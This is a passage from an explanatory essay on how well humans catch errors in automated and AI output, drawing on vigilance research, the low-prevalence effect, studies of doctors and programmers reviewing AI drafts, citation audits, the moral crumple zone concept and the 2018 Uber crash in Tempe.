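Pilots' minds wandered more when they were assigned to monitor, which is the most uncomfortable result for anyone who wants to appoint a monitor. At the highest level of automation, both pilots mostly watch the system work, yet the same people reported off-task thoughts at 21% of probes as the pilot flying and 41% as the pilot monitoring. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role may make a pilot feel less involved in the flight.

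The pilots' monitoring failed in this study without a vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time on watch. In laboratory experiments, most of the decline usually occurs within the first 15 minutes, so some of it should have appeared in 16.5 minutes. The pilots apparently avoided it because they never watched the instruments for long. Radio calls and daydreams interrupted them, but these interruptions also caused misses. A rule that only limited the length of a watch would therefore not prevent most of these failures.

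The sample was small, though, with only sixteen pilots. Each position in the sequence had only 47 or 48 callouts, so the study could easily have failed to detect a drop of ten percentage points, although a drop of that size would explain only a minority of the misses. The watches were also too short to show what happens in the fourth hour of a quiet flight. Only 26 callouts were due while pilots were busy, so the 42% figure is rough. Of the 35 misses, 12 fitted none of the explanations that Casner and Schooler tested.

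The experiment supports the conclusion that a human monitor is an imperfect safeguard, even one who is an expert and knows that an experimenter is watching. The pilots made three-quarters of their callouts. Casner went further in *Mission Impossible?*, UC Santa Barbara's news release about the study, saying, "This is a job for a robot, not a human being," but the experiment did not compare pilots with a robot.

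### When there is almost nothing to find

Rare targets cause problems even when nobody has to keep watch. Suppose a baggage screener examines X-ray images one at a time, taking as long as necessary to decide whether each contains a weapon. The rarity of weapons is still a problem, even though time on watch no longer is.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This rise in the miss rate when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in later laboratory work, untrained people have missed 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contained one.

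Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Because both settings used the same images, harder cases can't explain the difference. However, the session presumably differed in other ways too, since people tend to look harder when they know they are being tested.

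The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who regularly finds typing errors in AI drafts may still be bad at finding an invented case.

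People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. When most images contain no target, searchers learn to answer "nothing here" after a shorter look, often without inspecting the part of the image where a target is. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses to these incomplete searches. People may also press the wrong key out of habit. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes misses to fast responses and argues that such misses are easy to reduce. Letting people correct their last answer helps those who saw the target but answered too quickly, but it can't help those who never looked in the right place.

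Attempts to cure the effect have mostly disappointed. Wolfe and colleagues tried a series of changes, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms, so people had at least partly become readier to say yes. Later results are similar:

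- **Planted cases.** *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case.
- **Rewards.** In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, but rarity still influenced them more than reward did.
- **Eye tracking.** Giving searchers feedback about their own eye movements did not improve their searches.

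Rarer errors can still leave fewer mistakes after review, even when the reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors when 100 documents in 1,000 contain one, and 40% when only 10 do. Ten faulty documents get through in the first case and four in the second. The improved drafts contribute more to the lower total than the reviewer does.

### From clocks and X-rays to documents

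A false citation stays on the page while a reviewer works, whereas Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment and a late altitude callout is of little use. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes the fleeting signals of vigilance experiments from medical screening, where an image stays up until the expert moves on. Document reviewers can also usually set their own pace, which improves performance even in vigilance tasks, and they have no fixed watch to sit through. The decrement Mackworth measured is therefore a poor guide to how well a lawyer will check a brief, although someone who supervises an AI agent live for hours is in a position much closer to that of Mackworth's subjects.

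Medical screening is a better comparison, and there the low-prevalence effect appears in self-paced work. Self-pacing may even contribute to the effect, because a searcher who decides when to move on can do so too early. Invented citations were rare enough for the effect to matter in the newer ChatGPT versions that Liu and colleagues tested.

Checking citations has an advantage over searching an X-ray. A reviewer who looks up every case doesn't have to spot the false one by eye, because the database search will usually expose it. But when false citations are rare, the reviewer may stop looking them up, since after forty genuine cases the forty-first may hardly seem worth the trouble.

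Interruptions should harm a reviewer's work less than a pilot's, since the text will still be there afterward. But the reviewer has to remember which citations they had checked, and Casner and Schooler cite evidence that even brief diversions make people forget what they meant to do next. A written list of checked citations would help, though it can't show how carefully the reviewer read.

Of the vigilance findings, those on mind wandering probably apply best to reviewing AI output. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that people whose thoughts drift while they read understand less of the text and react less to its difficult passages. They can reread the page, but only if they notice that they have drifted. Mind wandering is likely to do the most damage when a reviewer has to judge whether a real source supports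 the claim that cites it.

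## How many errors people catch when they check AI drafts

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer messages from patients. The program drafts a reply, and the doctor is supposed to read it, correct any errors and send it. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues measured how well doctors check these drafts.

They recruited 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area and asked each of them to review and edit 18 AI-written replies. Four of the replies had serious faults, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

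- One got the name of a medicine wrong.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 doctors checked AI drafts that contained four errors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed any given error.

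Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the reply but left the error in. An employer who judged reviewers by how often they edit would have counted those doctors as careful.

Only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis error. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, so the error was mainly an omission. To notice it, a doctor had to work out from the parent's message what the child might have, which is most of the work of writing the reply without AI.

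Biro and colleagues suggest that the correct drafts made the doctors less watchful. That is plausible, but errors were not rare, since more than one draft in five was faulty. If the low-prevalence effect applies here too, doctors will catch an even smaller share of errors in a clinic whose drafts are usually right. They may also not realise that they are missing errors. After the test, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

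The study has no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Those doctors would also have missed things, so the results show how many errors get past a reviewer, not how many the AI adds. The patients weren't real, and doctors may take more care with real ones. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real pilot projects used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which the drafts often missed the clinical context. Doctors therefore don't simply accept the drafts as written, but heavy editing is weak evidence of checking, because many of Biro's doctors edited a reply without fixing its error.

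### Faulty advice in a randomised trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical references. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

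Three doctors then graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with faulty advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If doctors did no worse on the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice the average, or 28 points. The averages also include doctors who didn't use ChatGPT, since only about 70% chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

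The researchers conclude that the errors lowered performance by inducing automation bias, but their design does not fully support this. The comparison group received correct advice from ChatGPT rather than no advice, so a doctor who spotted an error and discarded the recommendation would still have been worse off than a colleague with the right answer on the screen. Part of the gap may therefore come from lacking correct advice rather than from following wrong advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

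An experiment with radiologists gives clearer evidence that a wrong suggestion can pull people away from the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists who ignored the suggestions would presumably have scored much higher than 19.8%, so the lack of a correct suggestion can't explain most of their drop. However, the suggestions were image ratings, not text written by a language model.

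*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI-written security fixes, summarises a similar test of programmers. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an old method of scrambling data that is no longer secure. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on the chatbot.

Results for programmers are less consistent when there is no deliberate sabotage. Perry and colleagues found that people using an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences on a single task. Asare and colleagues found that an AI assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. The amount of harm evidently depends on the task and how good the tool is at it. AI coding tools have improved greatly since those experiments.

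No comparable experiment seems to have tested practising lawyers on faulty AI drafts, although most of the formal verification duties apply to lawyers. The nearest evidence comes from a recent study of law students, which used tasks more structured than many real legal assignments (Minnesota Law Magazine, *Research Insights*, 2026). Practising lawyers know more law than students but also have more deadlines and more people to delegate to, so it is hard to guess whether they would catch more errors or fewer.

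### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Many AI tools now cite sources, partly so that users can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what doctors do with those citations. They built CORA, a program that searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. They gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each.

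For every question, the doctor first answered alone. The doctor then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and either kept or changed the original choice. Every rating had an instruction above it to judge the sources separately from whether the doctor believed the answer.

With CORA, the doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they handled disagreements with CORA was closely related to what they thought of its sources.

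| Situation | No source judged supportive | At least one source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

It was reasonable for the doctors to give weight to the sources. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found a supportive source, and 65.8% of the time on the others. A doctor who relies on a supportive source will usually benefit, which is also why the doctors were so vulnerable to error when a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

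The bottom row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and supportive sources were not assigned at random. Doctors already partly persuaded by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, so their rating of the sources may be partly a result of their change of mind. The gap between 92% and 35% is too wide to dismiss, but its exact size is unreliable.

These doctors looked at the cited evidence and judged it, but still gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, possibly because CORA had chosen the evidence. A lawyer who opens only the cases that an AI tool cites has a similar problem, since the tool may have left out a case that goes the other way. Checking against independent sources therefore has to include some that the tool didn't supply.

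### Professionals who were not swayed

Judges seem less suggestible. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on risk-assessment tools, which help judges estimate risks such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The tools have at most a very modest effect on decisions, and the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely on them too much. But a risk score is a single piece of information, and the judge still has to reach and explain a decision, whereas a finished draft already contains a decision and the reasons for it.

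A randomised trial in real clinics also found no sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A computer classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that the doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content. That seems too confident, because if the chatbot usually reached the conclusions the doctors would have reached anyway, copying it would leave the notes looking much the same. The trial also didn't test what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

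The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and accountability. A formal duty is meant to change the last of these.

### Does a duty to check make people check?

Psychologists were studying how well people catch errors by automated systems long before ChatGPT. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it.

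However, pilots who reported afterwards that they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This does not prove that employers should cultivate a sense of responsibility, because the researchers noticed the pattern only after the experiment and had not assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check. The experiment does suggest that telling professionals they will answer for the result may add little to the responsibility they already feel.

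Two experiments with students examined how automation changes what people notice. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides automation bias into omission errors, when people miss a problem that an automated aid did not flag, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid.

In the first experiment, 80 students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced the events requiring a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

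The students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway and did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without the aid. An aid can therefore improve the total result while making people much worse at catching its failures, so neither a reviewer's catch rate nor the quality of the finished work can be inferred from the other.

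The second experiment tested the verification duty itself. Skitka varied what she told the students about checking:

- The first group learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map.
- The second group learned that they *must* check every instruction.
- The third group also had to check every instruction, and in addition learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what the two kinds of error are and how to avoid them.

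Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction from the aid.

Each student or pair could make up to six errors of each kind. The first group made 3.84 commission errors on average and the second made 3.31, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The third group made 2.59, about 33% fewer than the first. The "Verify" prompt had no effect, and none of the measures reduced omission errors.

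Telling people to verify did little on its own, but explaining how people go wrong helped. Students who got the explanation still followed more than two in five of the aid's wrong instructions. The explanation also didn't help with problems the aid failed to mention, which are the ones that resemble the child's ketoacidosis in Biro's study. Students earning course credit had less at stake than a doctor or a lawyer, so the effect sizes probably won't carry over. Still, the notices on many AI products telling users to check the output are very similar to the prompt that made no difference.

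### Two people at one screen

The same experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the controls, while the co-pilot watched the same display and helped the pilot notice events. Both were told that they were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did no better than the individuals at avoiding either kind of error. Across the experiment, crews of one or two missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each independently had a 31% chance of missing an event, both would miss it less than 10% of the time. A small benefit from the second person might have gone undetected, but hardly one that cut the misses by two-thirds.

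It is less clear why the second person added so little. The multiplication problems must have taken up some of the co-pilot's attention, much as radio calls interrupted the monitoring pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator. Both students also had the same aid and may have waited for it together. Skitka also mentions social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share a task. In an earlier experiment she cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

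Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because a companion study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. The crew experiment in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) did not test a second person who works separately, without the aid and with no other tasks, so it doesn't show whether that kind of second review would help.

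### What gets into print

In all these experiments, researchers created the errors on purpose. To find out how many errors get through in ordinary work, they have to search finished documents. Scientific papers are the easiest to search because a computer can look up the titles in their references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives, where authors post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles.

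The audit had four steps:

1. The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large databases of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a language model to remove references to non-academic material and to repair badly extracted titles, and then searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked up the remainder on Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers had cited it consistently.
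4. They compared the share of references still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase as invented.

The fourth step corrects for real works that are missing from every database. Such works were missing before ChatGPT too, so subtracting the earlier rate removes them from the total. The method estimates how many references are invented but can't identify which ones. It also assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022.

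By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references were invented in bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% in SSRN (social science and law). If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the third step accepts an invented title once several authors have copied it.

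Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so spot checks are unreliable. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

ArXiv's moderators, who screen submissions before they appear, were the first of two groups that could have stopped these papers. The rate of invented references was about 4.5 times as high in the papers they rejected as in the papers they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. These figures are a poor measure of how well people check references, since arXiv doesn't ask its moderators to audit them. The moderators apparently rejected the papers for other faults that tend to accompany invented references.

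Journals come closer to a real test. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Authors, reviewers and editors had together removed about 15%. The sample excludes rejected papers, so journals may have stopped some invented references by rejecting the paper. Even so, 15% is low for an error that a title search would usually expose, which suggests that hardly anyone was searching.

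Conference papers in computer science have the same problem on a smaller scale. *GhostCite* (2026) examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, and flagged 2,530 as potentially problematic. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an audit of the same size that found invalid citations in 1.07% of papers and an increase of 80.9% in 2025.

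Zhao and colleagues also found that papers with more authors had far fewer invented references, which seems to contradict Skitka's result for crews. One possible explanation is that a larger team is more likely to include someone who knows the literature and notices an unfamiliar title. Larger teams may also include more senior people, who were less likely to cite invented work in this audit, or they may leave less of the writing to AI. The audit can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned authors to teams at random.

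An audit has the advantage that its subjects did not know they were being tested. Biro's doctors knew they were in a study, and 20 doctors are too few to show how common a problem is across a profession. But auditors see only the errors left in the finished work, and calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many errors were in the drafts that reviewers checked. In experiments, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that language models suggested were invented, compared with 2% or less of the references in finished papers. This difference doesn't show that authors catch nearly every invented reference, because most references in those papers probably never came from a language model, and auditors can't count the invented ones that authors deleted before submission.

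The audit also covered only titles that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues think that real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common and harder to detect. A title search would not have flagged the reply about the stomach bug either. Biro and colleagues could count that reply as an error only because they already knew what was wrong with the child.

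## The Uber test-car crash and the moral crumple zone

A person who misses an error they were supposed to catch is easy to blame, even if their employer arranged the job so that most people would have missed it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

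### How blame reaches the operator

Elish's argument has four steps:

1. Automation divides control over an action among many people, including designers, managers, regulators and the operator on duty.
2. The law and the public still look for one person in charge. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this although computers now do much of the flying.
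3. After an accident, attention turns to the nearest operator, whose actions are easy to see. The people who designed the controls or set the budget made their decisions long before.
4. The operator takes the blame, and the technology keeps its reputation.

Elish is writing about public blame and not legal liability, but she thinks that public blame can influence how the law develops.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no direct reading of the water level. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. It later came out that managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started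 the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

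French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had worked correctly and only the pilots could have failed.

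The operators made serious mistakes in both accidents. Elish doesn't deny this, but she objects to treating the mistakes in isolation. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and the blame fell on the software and the manufacturer. Elish notes that the overdoses became public only after months of inquiry, and she expects moral crumple zones to form mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity. She chose her cases to illustrate how moral crumple zones can form, so they can't show how often this happens.

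### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph under the control of Uber's software. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

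The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
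| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

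The system tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber relied on the operator to act during the delay, but the car gave her no signal that the delay had begun. An operator who waited for the alert would have had a fifth of a second to react.

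The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

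Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. According to a video service's records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said, however, that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone with a messaging program Uber's employees used (Newsday, 2023).

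An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still avoid the crash, according to the NTSB. The street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view. Vasquez could have braked at any moment.

### What Uber had arranged

Uber had trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, using motorised dummies as stand-ins, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. So the company knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, and it left operators to handle situations its software could not.

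Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two operators. One sat ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that having one operator per car let it run more cars. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

According to the NTSB, a second operator might have spotted a hazard, and having one in the car reminded the driver to do the job. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students caught no more than individuals did, which gives some reason to doubt that a second operator would have spotted more. The reminder is more convincing, since few people would stream a television show with a colleague in the next seat.

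Every car also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber could not say how often it checked them, and it usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The rate of violations can't be calculated from these figures, because the company mostly checked people it already suspected, but they were enough to show that the ban alone was not working.

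Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. But investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings, so her clean record is weak evidence that she paid attention on those trips.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors:

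- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to watch a usually reliable system less closely than it needs.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles well enough.

When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that trigger a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It had also changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These precautions look more obvious in hindsight than they were, but Uber, unlike Vasquez, was clearly able to take them.

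### Who answered for the crash

Vasquez was soon blamed for the crash. The first headlines were about the car, but coverage turned to her after the release of video showing her looking down. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief telling a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver could face charges.

Prosecutors took the same view. In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate the driver further, as Fortune (2019) reported. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and that she pleaded not guilty.

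The case ended in July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. According to Newsday, her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car a crash was a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Because of the plea, no jury chose between those arguments or decided which phone she had been looking at. Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* presented the plea as the answer to a long debate about who was responsible.

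Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew more than ninety test cars from Arizona, according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The state's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

The case only partly fits Elish's account. The operator was the only person convicted, and Uber avoided criminal liability, but the crash still set the technology back. Uber lost its Arizona programme, other companies slowed their own plans, and the NTSB criticised Uber at length in its report.

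Companies do not always avoid criminal liability. In September 2026, a Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary homicide over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in the Sahel, which killed all 116 people on board. It fined the company €225,000, France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. The case is an imperfect comparison because the pilots died, so prosecutors could not have charged them instead. The families also waited twelve years for a verdict.

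### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Elish's argument is strongest where the operator has only seconds to act, misleading information or no power to stop the system. The Air France pilots had a warning that discouraged the right move, and the operators at Three Mile Island had to guess the water level. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake. The only information she lacked was a timely alert from the car, and her job was to watch the road without waiting for one.

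Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, nevertheless presents Vasquez's behaviour as an example of the vigilance decrement. The timing doesn't support this, because she did not start out attentive and gradually drift. She put her phone in the console about 15 minutes before setting off, and the streaming began a few minutes before the car reached a public road. Complacency built up over 73 earlier trips is a better explanation, and the one the NTSB prefers. But she could still have chosen not to stream a television show, whereas Casner and Schooler's daydreaming pilots couldn't simply decide to stop their minds wandering.

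It was therefore reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for what she did that night, but much less reasonable to hold only her responsible. On any single trip, an operator could have put the phone away and watched the road. But over thousands of trips, with one person in each car and hardly any checks, it was predictable that some operators would not, and only Uber could change that. Elish's definition concerns people who had little control over the failure, so it fits Vasquez poorly. Elish's argument still explains why Vasquez was the only defendant even though Uber was also responsible.

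### When the reviewer has time

A lawyer reviewing an AI draft is in a much better position than any of these operators, because the lawyer has time to check the draft and can refuse to file it. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for fabricated citations that they could have caught with a search. Calling these lawyers moral crumple zones would stretch the term to cover anyone blamed for an error that a computer made first.

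A person with a formal duty to check can still be a moral crumple zone if someone else decides how much time the checking gets. Suppose an employer gives a reviewer 30 AI drafts to approve in an eight-hour day, each with ten citations. That leaves at most 96 seconds per citation. If opening a source and reading the relevant passage takes five minutes, checking them all would take 25 hours. The reviewer can check some of the citations properly or glance at all of them, but either way will have signed off on every error that gets through.

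Some reviewers have enough time but can't safely disagree with the system. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive software in child welfare or housing cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. They are formally allowed to override the software, but doing so exposes them to more criticism than agreeing would, at least until the software's mistakes come to light.

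A useful test is whether a competent person, working under the conditions the employer had set, would probably have caught the error. Most lawyers with a week to check a single brief would find an invented case, so missing one is their own fault. A reviewer with 30 drafts a day probably would not find it. Cases are harder to judge when the person could have objected to the conditions. A partner in a law firm can turn work away or ask a court for more time, while a new employee who complains about the workload may lose the job. The test should therefore take account of whether the person could realistically have refused.

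### Proposals to tie liability to control

Htin, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, proposes to build this idea into the law of negligence, which decides when someone must pay for harm caused by carelessness. American courts often explain negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a $1,000 check would remove a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss, skipping it is negligent because the check costs less than the expected loss of $5,000.

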